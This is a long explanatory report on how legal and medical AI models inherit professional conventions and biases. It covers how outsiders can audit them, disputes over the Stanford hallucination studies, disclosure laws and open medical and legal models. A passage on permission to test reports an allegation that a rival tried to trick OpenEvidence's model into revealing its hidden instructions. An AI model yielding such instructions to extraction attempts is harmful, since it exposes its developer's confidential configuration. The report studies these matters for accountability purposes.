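The project's supporters had a serious case. The pilot was limited to research related to COVID-19, the model stayed inside the secure system, and the researchers left out people who had told their GP not to share their records for research. Data on the whole population also helps research on rare diseases and on minorities, whom smaller collections often miss. If the researchers had asked each person for consent, the people who replied would probably have differed from those who didn't, and the model might have worked less well for people who didn't reply.

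These are good but incomplete answers to the worry that a stranger will read someone's medical history. A detailed history can identify a person even without a name, and a model can sometimes memorise parts of its training data. But they don't really address the GPs' complaint, which was about permission. Patients tell GPs things in confidence, and the GPs passed on the records for a stated purpose. Because the GPs promised that confidence, they should decide whether training a general predictive model fits the purpose, however secure the computer is. It is also better to ask them before training, which is hard to undo.

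Law firms face a similar problem when they fine-tune a model on their own documents. Suppose a firm acts for two competing companies and keeps the teams working for them apart. A model trained on both sets of files could give one team information from the other team's files, even if no document left the firm.

### What professional bodies require of the user

The ABA addressed this risk in Formal Opinion 512, its July 2024 guidance on generative AI. A lawyer needs a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type. A standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough, because the client has to understand the particular risk. Under the opinion, lawyers must also understand a tool's limits, check its output as carefully as the task requires, and supervise colleagues who use it. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for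 the time spent using and checking the tool, but not for the time it saved.

The opinion is advisory, since state courts and bars discipline US lawyers. Texas's ethics committee issued similar guidance in February 2025. That June, the High Court in London dealt with two cases in which lawyers had relied on authorities that didn't exist. It referred lawyers to their regulators and warned that others could face contempt proceedings.

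In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, likewise advised that a doctor who uses AI remains responsible for the decision. It said the doctor should be able to give reasons for following or rejecting the AI's recommendation.

Under these rules, an injured client or patient always has someone to complain about. But the rules rely on professionals to notice problems they may be badly placed to see. A notary can check a citation fairly easily, but may not notice that a fluent draft leaves out a required disclosure. And professionals can't check whether the vendor trained the model on somebody else's confidential records.

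### Should vendors or AI systems have duties of their own?

One response is to give the vendor some of the duties. In 2016 the Yale law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that collect personal data as "information fiduciaries", which would owe their users care, confidentiality and loyalty, much as doctors and lawyers do. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company funded by advertising would then owe loyalty to its users while its shareholders profited from exploiting them.

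The objection applies to OpenEvidence. A duty of loyalty to users alone would also leave out the people who most need its protection, because OpenEvidence's users are doctors and the people who get hurt are patients, who may never have heard of the company. Narrower duties are easier to write. A California law in force since January 2026 bars AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice, and lets licensing boards act against the companies responsible. The law would cover the false credentials that Shen and colleagues found.

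A vendor can also become a regulated firm. In May 2025 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorised Garfield AI, which uses AI to help businesses recover small debts. Named solicitors answer for its work, and the firm's insurance protects clients. This seems the most complete way to transfer a profession's duties to an AI service, but it works by making human lawyers responsible for the model's work. It would also be hard to extend to a company such as Thomson Reuters, which sells tools to thousands of firms and has no clients of its own in their cases.

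Other proposals would give duties to the AI itself. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued in 2025 that the law should do this without giving AI agents rights, and that developers should design the agents to refuse to break the law. But a model has no money to pay damages. If its developer pays instead, the duty is really the developer's, and if nobody pays, the company can avoid responsibility by blaming the model.

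The proposal is more useful as a design standard. A court could ask whether the model did what a careful lawyer would have done, and hold the vendor responsible if it didn't. But professional duties have exceptions that require judgement. For example, the ABA's model rules let a lawyer reveal a confidence to prevent someone's death. A model that has only one side of a conversation might reveal a secret because it mistook a joke for a threat, or keep one when a life was in danger.

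Product liability doesn't depend on whether a model owes anyone a duty, because an injured person only has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The EU's 2024 product liability directive counts software as a product, and member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law. A patient injured by a defective medical AI could then claim against the company that made it. A client who lost a lawsuit because of a defective legal AI generally couldn't, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

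## How could an outsider audit such a model?

Anyone who wants to stop an AI product repeating a profession's bias has to find out where the bias came from. Suppose an outsider notices that a clinical model tends to write "claims to be in pain" about patients on Medicaid and "reports pain" about patients with private insurance. This difference has at least five possible causes, and the outsider can't tell them apart from the output alone. The base model may have learned it from general text, or the developer may have introduced it by training on licensed hospital notes. Graders may have preferred sceptical summaries. The search software may have fetched an old note with the same wording, or the developer may have given the model hidden instructions to be wary of requests for painkillers.

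The fix depends on the source of the bias. Changing instructions or a search index is much easier than retraining a model. If the bias came from the licensed notes, the hospital may also want to look at how its doctors write.

### What each kind of access can establish

An auditor with black-box access can only send questions and read the answers. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal activity. For some parts of an audit, the auditor needs the training text or documents such as licences and rubrics.

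| What the auditor can reach | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Whether the product follows a convention, and how often | Which part of the system is responsible |
| Weights and internal activity | Whether the model has the association even without search or hidden instructions | Which text or grader taught it |
| Training text | How common the convention is in the corpus | Whether the model learned it from there |
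| Licences, rubrics and instructions | What the developer could use and chose to reward | Whether this changed the model's behaviour |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access, because it gives evidence about the actual system and shows how it would behave in practice. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more. These positions are compatible, because a model's answers can show that a product treats Medicaid patients differently but seldom show why.

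Even the answers can be hard to interpret. When Chen and colleagues compared Thomson with closed models, they couldn't rule out that the other companies were routing questions between models or adding their own instructions. They left those models out of one safety test because hidden filters would probably have made the comparison unfair. An outsider testing a finished legal or medical product has the same difficulty.

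An auditor can narrow down the source of a convention by testing related models. If Qwen, the open model Thomson is built on, already shows the convention, Westlaw isn't needed to explain it. If only Thomson shows it, the cause is probably something Thomson Reuters added, which could be the legal text, the graders or the search tool.

Auditors can learn more from intermediate versions of a model. Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London also made Snowdon, a version of Qwen with its values adjusted. It scored 85.3 on the test of political neutrality, between Qwen's 51.5 and Thomson's 97.3. Adjusting the values was therefore probably enough to produce most of the improvement, whatever the professional text contributed later. Few developers publish scores for intermediate versions, and outsiders usually see only the finished product.

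### A black-box audit, step by step

The auditor starts by choosing one convention and writing down what would count as following it. The Chicago hospital study found that notes about Medicaid patients had much higher odds of containing negative descriptors, so an auditor could ask whether a clinical model's summaries express more doubt about these patients. "Claims" and "insists" would count as doubt, but "says" and "reports" would not. Setting these criteria before seeing any answers stops the auditor from redefining doubt to fit the results.

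Next, the auditor writes pairs of cases that differ in one fact. Both versions describe the same 45-year-old with the same back pain, and only the insurance changes. The insurance should appear where a real record would put it, since an odd mention might affect the answer. Clinicians should then check that the changed fact does not change the correct answer. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research*, on testing a Singaporean legal assistant, warns that small changes in how a legal question is framed can do so. In the medical example, insurance may affect which drug a patient can afford, so the auditor should compare how the answers express doubt, not which drug they recommend.

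Some pairs should differ in a fact that ought to matter, such as whether the patient gave two contradictory accounts. Without such pairs, a model that never expresses doubt would look perfectly fair, even though it fails to warn the next doctor about a confused patient. TenetBench includes legitimate requests to guard against a similar mistake.

The auditor then runs every case several times, each in a new conversation, because a model can answer the same question differently. The auditor should complete all the runs within a short period, recording the date and any version number, and put them in random order so that an update halfway through doesn't affect only one group.

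The auditor first deletes insurance details and product names from the answers, so that the clinicians scoring them don't know which version of the case or which product each answer came from. At least two clinicians should score the same sample independently, and the auditor should report how often they agreed.

Finally, the auditor gives the same cases to a general model and, if possible, to the base model. Suppose the clinical product's output expresses doubt about 15 per cent of Medicaid patients and 10 per cent of the others. If the general model has the same 5-point gap, the auditor has found a bias but no sign that the clinical corpus caused it.

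An auditor who wants to trace a convention to a particular publisher could look for copied mistakes. Paul Hellyer's study of citators identified about 135 citations that KeyCite had missed or mislabelled. If Thomson repeated those errors much more often than Qwen did, Westlaw's labels would be the likely source. Agreement on the correct labels would be much weaker evidence, since a model could get those right by reading the opinions. Even shared errors wouldn't show whether Thomson had learned the labels in training or looked them up.

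### How many cases are enough?

For two separate groups of cases, a standard formula gives the number needed in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates the auditor wants to tell apart. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so if there were no real difference, the auditor would wrongly report one 5 per cent of the time. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80 per cent.

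To distinguish a rate of 10 per cent from one of 15 per cent, the auditor needs 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05², or about 680 cases per group, which makes 1,360 answers in total. If two clinicians each spend five minutes on every answer, scoring takes about 227 hours of their combined time.

Pairing can reduce the number of cases an auditor needs, because most of the variation between cases cancels out if the two versions of a case usually get the same score. Suppose the model's answers express doubt about only the Medicaid patient in 6 per cent of pairs, and about only the privately insured patient in 1 per cent. The auditor then needs about 220 pairs to detect the difference. Pairing does not help if answers to the two versions differ as much as answers to unrelated cases.

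Repeating cases shows how consistent the model is, but it can't replace writing more cases, because the number of different cases determines how far the result generalises. Running 100 cases seven times gives 700 answers. If answers to the same case have a correlation of 0.5, those 700 carry about as much information as 175 independent answers (700 ÷ [1 + 6 × 0.5]).

Comparing two models takes even more cases. If the general model expresses doubt about 10 per cent of both groups, an auditor needs about 1,250 cases per group for each model to show that the clinical model's 5-point gap is larger than the general model's. An auditor who tests 20 conventions at the 5 per cent level should also expect about one false alarm, and so should either use a stricter threshold or repeat the test on new cases.

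### Looking inside the model

A model can pass a black-box test and still have the association inside it. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, examined how three small open-weight models represent a user's expertise. They fed each model sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers. They did the same with sentences by beginners and subtracted one average from the other:

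e = average activity for experts − average activity for novices

The result, e, is a direction in the model's internal space. The researchers could calculate an expertise score for any new prompt by measuring how far the model's activity pointed in that direction. They then asked the model questions from 20 professions, adding details such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm low income", and compared this score with the reading level of the answer.

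The expertise scores differed between demographic groups more than the reading levels did. Income affected the answers, but race and gender made little difference. The internal differences didn't follow one familiar prejudice. Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to white and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian ones, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users.

To check that the direction had an effect, the researchers pushed the models' activity along it during a hiring task with 111 CVs. Gemma-2-2B recommended hiring 49.6 per cent of candidates normally, 74.6 per cent when pushed towards "expert" and 24.8 per cent when pushed towards "novice". Without pushing, hiring rates didn't differ significantly by race or gender.

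This is good evidence that the direction can influence decisions, and weaker evidence that the models are biased in a way that matters. The direction also meant different things in different models. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones. The researchers tested small models with a few fixed templates, and they measured how a model represents a user's competence, which isn't a professional norm.

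An auditor could adapt the method by contrasting notes that trust a patient with notes that doubt one, then checking whether the word "Medicaid" shifts the model towards doubt. A hidden association would matter even if the model's answers looked fair, because later fine-tuning by a hospital or law firm might cause it to affect those answers. Researchers could also compare this measurement in the small Thomson model and its open base, Qwen3.6-35B, to see what Thomson Reuters' training changed. They still couldn't distinguish the influence of the headnotes from that of the graders.

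### Was a particular text in the training data?

A membership inference test is an attempt to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed how to do this with only black-box access. They trained a second model to recognise how the first model's predictions differ between its training data and other data. Their examples included hospital discharge records, where just learning that a patient's record was in the training data could reveal something private.

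A text may be predictable to a model even if the training data included only something similar. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flagged texts that closely resembled training texts but were not in the training data. They describe an auditor who accuses a company in court, where the company discredits the test by running it on similar texts.

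It would be especially hard to tell whether a model trained on Westlaw's headnotes, because editors generally follow the court's own language. Suppose a test flags 90 per cent of texts the model trained on and 5 per cent of unrelated texts. A flag is then 18 times as likely for a training text as for an unrelated one. But if the test also flags 60 per cent of headnotes that weren't in the training data but whose opinions were, a flag is only 1.5 times as likely for a headnote the model trained on as for one of these, which is very weak evidence.

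Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that outsiders can't reliably determine how often a test for whether a model trained on a text gives false alarms. To do so, an auditor needs to know how the same model would behave if it hadn't trained on the text. Outsiders can't efficiently retrain a large model to find out, and they don't know exactly what else was in its training data.

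The same researchers think three other methods can be sound. The first uses "canaries", random pieces of text that a data holder plants in advance. For example, a publisher could write 1,000 versions of a harmless sentence and put a randomly chosen one in its collection. A model that wasn't trained on the collection would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving that version the highest probability. In the second method, the publisher watermarks its text with a subtle statistical pattern. In the third, an auditor gets the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage word for word.

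The first two methods need the holder's help before training starts, so they suit a publisher that suspects copying better than an outsider investigating the publisher. Anyone can try extraction, but it has to be done without the search tool, because a product that searches Westlaw may perfectly quote a headnote it has just looked up. Failing to extract a passage proves little, since a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

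A sound test for whether a journal was in a model's training data could be useful for auditing OpenEvidence, whose press releases don't make clear which licensed journals it trained on. But a positive result wouldn't show that the model picked up a particular habit from that journal.

### The Stanford study of legal research tools

The best-known outside audit of professional AI products measured their errors. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before testing. The set included 80 general research questions, 70 that depended on a particular place or time, 30 that asked for simple facts and 22 that contained a false premise. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, pasted each question into the products by hand.

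They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, such as a real but irrelevant case. One of three people graded each answer, and a fourth regraded a sample of 48 without seeing the first grades. The two grades matched for 85.4 per cent of the sample, an agreement of 0.77 after correction for chance.

The final results appeared in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, where Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) reported that the three products hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time.

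| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | 17% |

With 202 questions, the margins of error on the hallucination rates are about 5 to 6 percentage points, so the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw is unlikely to be due to chance. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

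The researchers also tried to find out why the products hallucinated. The products list the documents they retrieve, so the team could compare these with the answers. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 per cent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20 per cent of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28 and 61 per cent respectively. This is more than most black-box audits can do, but the researchers couldn't see which passages the model had received, and they say they couldn't identify a single point of failure for each error.

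One pattern does seem to involve a professional convention. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case with a red KeyCite flag. If so, a flag that editors created to warn lawyers about bad law instead hid the source of the rule.

### The dispute over access

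The first version of the study, in May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only Thomson Reuters' practical guides for lawyers, instead of Westlaw's main AI research tool. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports the criticism that this made the comparison unfair. One test question was why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case. She hadn't, and Ask Practical Law AI failed to say so. When Greg Lambert, who works at a large law firm, put the question to the main Westlaw tool, it corrected the mistake.

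Magesh and colleagues replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the main tool. In Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, the executive Emily Colbert writes that the company provided access after reading the paper in the days before publication, but the researchers say access came after they released their first results.

The criticism of the first version was fair, but testing the right tool didn't support Thomson Reuters' claims either. That tool gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) reports the company's response that the tool was roughly 90 per cent accurate in internal tests based on how customers use it.

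Both figures could be right. The Stanford questions were deliberately difficult, and the researchers say their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail on lawyers' everyday questions. Only the vendors know what lawyers normally ask. But an outsider can examine the Stanford questions and dispute the grading, which isn't possible with a company's unpublished test.

LexisNexis objected that the researchers had never contacted it, that it had found far fewer hallucinations in its own analysis, and that it had released a better version in late April. It also advertised the result, telling customers in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that its product did much better than Thomson Reuters's.

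Thomson Reuters also asked that benchmarks be "established in partnership with those working in the industry", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). Partnership would have prevented the mix-up over products, but it would also let the companies being tested help choose the questions. It might be better for vendors to comment publicly on the method before testing begins.

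### Later audits and missing vendors

Two years later, another Stanford team got similar accuracy figures on a different task. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about US states' unemployment insurance laws. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58 per cent of the time and LexisNexis's 64 per cent. The team's own tool, STARA, scored 83 per cent.

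The two commercial tools failed in opposite ways. Westlaw's tool found 91 per cent of the laws that existed, but half of its yes answers were wrong. LexisNexis's tool found only 29 per cent of the laws, but 69 per cent of its yes answers were right. A lawyer could correct many of the Westlaw tool's mistakes by checking each citation, but would have to redo the survey to find the laws that LexisNexis's tool had missed.

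The answer key also had omissions. Government lawyers had spent more than six months compiling it, but STARA found programmes in five states that they had missed. Correcting such omissions raised STARA's score to 92 per cent. However, the team checked only STARA's apparent mistakes, because the commercial tools had too many, so some of Westlaw's 596 false positives may also have been correct results. Some of the researchers had helped build STARA, and Westlaw's 300-character limit meant the team had to give it a shorter background. The corrected score therefore isn't fairly comparable with the other two.

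Other audits have struggled to include the big vendors. Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, published its first legal report in February 2025. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that LexisNexis withdrew from it because a product upgrade had made the results out of date.

Vals AI's report on legal research followed in October. Law firms and academics graded the answers without knowing who had produced them. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that ChatGPT was accurate 80 per cent of the time, the same as the average of three legal products, while lawyers scored 71 per cent. For the quality of their sources, the legal products scored 76 per cent and ChatGPT scored 70.

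Those products came from Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't take part, and vLex withdrew before publication, saying the test didn't suit enterprise tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. If vendors can leave at that stage, the average published score may well be higher than the average for all entrants. Vals AI could require entrants to agree to publication before they see any results, much as medical researchers register a trial before it starts.

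The questions may also favour one part of the profession. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* lists large commercial firms such as Paul Weiss and Paul Hastings among those that helped write them.

Law firms and vendors also run their own tests. In an Australian benchmark by the law firm Allens (2025), 23 senior lawyers marked answers in ten areas of law, but the published report left out Harvey, CoCounsel and Lexis+ AI. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters had experienced attorneys review CoCounsel on 50 complex tasks from a benchmark the company designed itself. The company knows its customers' work well, but it also chose the tasks used to judge its own product.

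All these results go out of date quickly. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the best score on a benchmark built by Harvey rose from about 7 per cent in May 2026 to 25 per cent in October. That score counts only legal matters that a system completes in full. In June, the best model without special tools met about 83 per cent of the individual criteria. An auditor should therefore decide in advance whether to count partly correct work, since this choice can make the same technology look nearly finished or barely useful.

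These audits measured whether answers were right, complete and well sourced, but none tested for a profession's conventions. A model can score well on all three measures while sorting cases exactly as Westlaw's editors do.

### Permission to test

Magesh and colleagues pasted in their questions by hand, partly because LexisNexis's terms prohibited automated access. Such a rule can limit an audit's ability to detect bias, even if it never mentions bias, because manual entry restricts the number of cases an auditor can test. With about 200 cases per group, an auditor can distinguish a rate of 10 per cent from one of 20 per cent, but not from one of 15 per cent.

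Other contracts forbid customers to publish performance tests. Lawyers call such terms DeWitt clauses, after a computer scientist whose database tests Oracle objected to in the 1980s. Mike Dahn, Thomson Reuters's head of Westlaw product management, wrote after the Stanford study that the company encourages customers to compare its products with others. That is welcome, but the comparisons help the public only if customers are free to publish them.

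Auditors could also reasonably worry about being sued, because their tests can look like attempted theft. In February 2025, OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, accusing it of using a clinician's credentials to gain access and then trying to trick the model into revealing its instructions. A company has good reason to object if a rival does this, but an independent researcher might ask similar questions to find out whether hidden instructions caused a bias.

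Auditors face less risk from US criminal law than they once did. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington decided that researchers who broke websites' terms to test for discrimination would not be committing a crime under the main US computer fraud law. The company behind the model could still close an auditor's accounts or sue the auditor for breach of contract.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for AI research. Companies would promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and report problems responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. A competitor or criminal could pretend to be a researcher, so someone would have to vet applicants. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities do this, so that companies wouldn't choose their own critics.

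A voluntary promise protects researchers only from the companies that make it. A law could instead void contract terms that forbid good-faith testing, while limiting how many questions testers can ask and how much they can copy. Even without such a law, large law firms and hospitals could refuse to buy a product unless the contract lets them test it and publish the results.

### What developers must disclose

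Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Providers of older models have until August 2027. The official template requires considerable detail about websites, including the names of the most heavily used domains. For content licensed commercially from rights holders, providers need only state whether such licences exist and whether they cover text, images or other media. A summary could therefore confirm that a provider had licensed some text without naming the publisher.

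The EU rule may not cover many domain models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Thomson Reuters' final training run took only three weeks and cost little, so the company probably falls below that threshold. Alibaba would then have to provide a summary for Qwen, but it would not cover the Westlaw text, and no other company would have to provide one that did.

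California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, is more useful here because it also covers companies that substantially modify a model, including by fine-tuning. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they bought or licensed any, and whether they used synthetic data. The summary could reveal that a hospital group or publisher had supplied text, but not the terms of the licence, the text itself or how much weight it had in training. It would not have to list a journal that the product only searches.

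US rules on clinical software encourage developers to show their sources. Software that advises doctors can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance, revised in January 2026, also recommends describing the software's logic and data. Citing articles makes the review condition easier to meet, so doctors are likely to see the documents a service retrieved. They may learn little about the training text or the articles that ranked too low to appear. Developers of exempt software also don't have to submit evidence to the agency before selling it.

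A separate federal rule that took effect in January 2025 required vendors of certified health-record software to give users details of the predictive tools they supply, including how the developers chose the training data and whether the tool uses race. These requirements came closer than the other rules to what an auditor of medical bias would want, though hospitals would see the details and the public might not. In December 2025 the US health department proposed dropping them.

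### Letting an inspector see the corpus

Developers have a reasonable argument against publishing more. For Thomson Reuters, learning which documents to keep for training was an expensive part of the work. A competitor that knew which ones it kept could look for similar documents elsewhere. The AI company xAI made a related argument when it sued over AB 2013 in December 2025, saying the law would force it to reveal trade secrets.

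The argument for secrecy is weaker for the headnotes, since any Westlaw subscriber can read them one at a time. The secrets are the selection of headnotes, the rewritten versions and the weight given to each. But publishing clinical notes could expose patients even after the holder has removed their names.

A trusted inspector could examine either kind of corpus without publishing it. For example, the inspector could work inside a hospital's secure system, count how often "claims" appears in notes about patients with each type of insurance, and release only the totals, leaving out groups of fewer than, say, ten patients. This would protect privacy better than sending the notes to a university, though it would still give one more person access to confidential records.

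The inspector's independence would need protecting too. Resaro tested the Singapore Academy of Law's research assistant in a programme led by the country's technology regulator, and checked whether its answers were correct, complete and consistent. This shows that an owner can allow outside testing. But Resaro's public summary gives no scores, so lawyers can't tell from it how well the assistant did. A regulator could choose the inspector, charge the developer for the work and require the main results to be published, good or bad.

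The most useful thing to give an inspector may be two copies of the model, one saved just before training on the corpus and one just after. Running the same paired cases on both would show what that stage of training changed, without the effects of the graders, search tool and hidden instructions. This would be less precise than training one model with the corpus and another without it, because the stage may include other material, as Thomson's continued pretraining included general text. But developers usually save such copies during training, so the inspector could make the comparison without paying for another training run.

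## How do open and proprietary domain models compare?

Very few developers of domain models publish the training text and intermediate checkpoints that an outsider would need to trace a bias to its source. Many call a model "open" after releasing little more than the finished weights.

### What "open" can mean

Open weights let anyone download a model and run it on their own computers. Open data let anyone read the text the model was trained on. An open licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, including for profit. A model can have one of these without the others.

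SaulLM is a family of legal models that the legal AI company Equall began releasing in 2024. Equall made the first one by further training Mistral 7B, a general open-weight model, on about 30 billion tokens of legal text. The resulting model's licence allows almost any use, but the French company Mistral has not disclosed what data it used to train Mistral 7B. If SaulLM's drafts tended to favour landlords, an outsider couldn't check whether that tendency came from Mistral's data.

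Most open medical models are built on general models whose developers have not published the pretraining text. These include the first Meditron, which researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, built on Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, and MedGemma, which Google built on its own Gemma 3.

| Model | Weights | Training text | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaulLM-7B (law, 2024) | Downloadable | Base model's text undisclosed | Commercial use allowed |
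| Meditron-70B (medicine, 2023) | Downloadable | Base model's text undisclosed, some medical text published | Meta's licence, with some limits |
| MedGemma-27B (medicine, 2025) | Downloadable | Not released | Google's terms, with some limits |
| Baichuan-M3 (medicine, 2026) | Downloadable | Not released | Commercial use allowed |
| Apertus-70B-MeditronFO (medicine, 2026) | Downloadable | Published, including the base model's | Base model allows commercial use |
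| Small Thomson model (law, 2026) | Available to researchers | Not released | Non-commercial research only |
| Thomson, OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI, Baichuan-M4 | Not released | Not released | Access through the company's service |

A developer can also stop releasing its models openly. The Chinese company Baichuan let anyone download its M3 medical model but has kept the weights of M4, released in June 2026, to itself. Hospitals that downloaded M3 can keep using it, but they have to go through Baichuan to use M4, the better model.

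Open and proprietary models also overlap, since Thomson Reuters built its closed model on the open-weight Qwen.

### A medical model with published training text

In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much performance a developer gives up by publishing everything. They started from general models whose developers had also published their training data. The largest was Apertus-70B, from Switzerland.

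*Apertus* (2025) describes a model pretrained only on web text, excluding sites whose owners had opted out by January 2025, even where older crawls had already copied them. Its developers also released copies of the model saved during training. For the version released in October 2026, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) points to a public list of every training dataset, with its version and licence. Respecting opt-outs is fair to publishers, but it gives those who guard their text closely less influence on what the model learns.

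For the medical training, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues assembled about 534,000 questions and answers. Some of the questions came from public collections, which include many exam questions. A model wrote others, basing them either on 14,192 clinical guidelines or on tricky patient cases that clinicians had invented.

Four clinicians rewrote the prompts that produced the new questions. One draft prompt told the model to avoid "outdated" treatments. The clinicians narrowed this instruction because an older drug may be the best one available in a poor country. They also removed wording that assumed an American setting. Developers of closed models may make similar corrections, but outsiders rarely see the instruction or the reason for changing it.

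A published corpus can still contain errors. A clinician checked 60 items from an early version and rejected a sixth of them. The team changed its process to prevent the errors the clinician had found, but two AI checkers flagged around a tenth of a larger sample. The checkers were not very reliable, catching only three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations. Because the corpus is published, other doctors can at least look for the remaining errors.

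The results show what openness cost on a set of five medical tests.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Apertus-70B before medical training | 48.35% |
| Apertus-70B-MeditronFO | 54.56% |
| Gemma-3-27B with the same medical training | 58.65% |
| MedGemma-27B | 63.75% |

The published medical text closed 40 per cent of the gap between Apertus and MedGemma, leaving about 9.2 points. In the Gemma row, the same medical training gave a score 4.1 points higher when applied to Gemma, so the base model probably accounts for that part of the gap. The other 5.1 points reflect what Google did differently in its own medical training, which could be better data, better methods or both.

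Other tests ranked the models differently. When three AI judges compared answers to difficult patient cases, the Gemma version made with published medical text beat MedGemma 57.1 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The Apertus version won 35.8 per cent. On HealthBench, medical training raised Apertus's score by 9.9 points, or 4.6 after adjusting for longer answers. The training also made four of the six models much worse at following instructions, which could be a problem for a hospital that needs summaries in a fixed format.

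OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b generated the answers in this corpus, and OpenAI has not published that model's training text. An auditor can therefore read every answer MeditronFO was trained on and find a questionable habit, but cannot trace it to its source in gpt-oss's training text.

### Free collections of court decisions

The best-known open collection of American law is the Caselaw Access Project. Harvard Law School's library scanned about 40 million pages of court reports, containing roughly 6.7 million decisions. A start-up called Ravel Law helped pay for the work, and in return Harvard restricted bulk downloads for several years. LexisNexis bought Ravel in 2017. Since the restrictions ended in 2024, anyone can download the whole collection.

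It contains court decisions officially published in books up to about 2020. It leaves out most trial court decisions, the parties' filings, and headnotes that are still in copyright. A model trained on it would learn a lot about how appeal judges reason about evictions but very little about ordinary eviction hearings, which may last a few minutes and produce no written opinion.

The collection can keep headnotes old enough to be out of copyright, but not Westlaw's modern ones. A developer who relied on the free text could therefore teach a model how editors summarised the law a century ago, but not how they summarise it now.

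CourtListener, run by the non-profit Free Law Project, is better for recent law because it collects new opinions from many American courts every day. It also links each opinion to later ones that cite it, but these links don't fully replace a citator. In June 2024, for example, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision about when courts should defer to government agencies. Thousands of opinions cite *Chevron*, and a lawyer can't tell from a list of them which one overruled it. Software can read the citing passages and try to label them, but somebody has to check the labels, and the publishers' own editors often disagree.

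Some collections that are free to read are not open data, so a developer can't assume that their text is available for training. CanLII, a non-profit that lets anyone read Canadian law online, sued the AI company Caseway in 2024, alleging that Caseway had copied its collection in bulk. CanLII pays to collect and prepare the decisions, so it had a reason to object.

### What open medical text leaves out

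PubMed Central, a free archive run by the US National Library of Medicine, holds millions of full-text journal articles, but publishers allow reuse of only some. The articles describe trials, new treatments and unusual cases, but rarely an ordinary appointment in which a doctor reassures a patient and orders no tests.

Clinical notes would help fill this gap, but a hospital can't responsibly publish its patients' notes. The Boston notes used to train ClinicalBERT are available only to approved researchers, and they come largely from intensive care. An open medical corpus may therefore contain fewer remarks that a patient "claims" to be in pain, but also less about how doctors handle everyday problems.

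MeditronFO depended heavily on exam-style material. When its developers removed parts of the corpus one at a time, removing the public questions lowered scores the most. This result is partly circular, because most of the tests were multiple-choice exams. Exam writers have conventions too. Their cases usually include the facts needed for an answer and have one best choice, whereas a real patient may forget an important symptom or have two illnesses at once.

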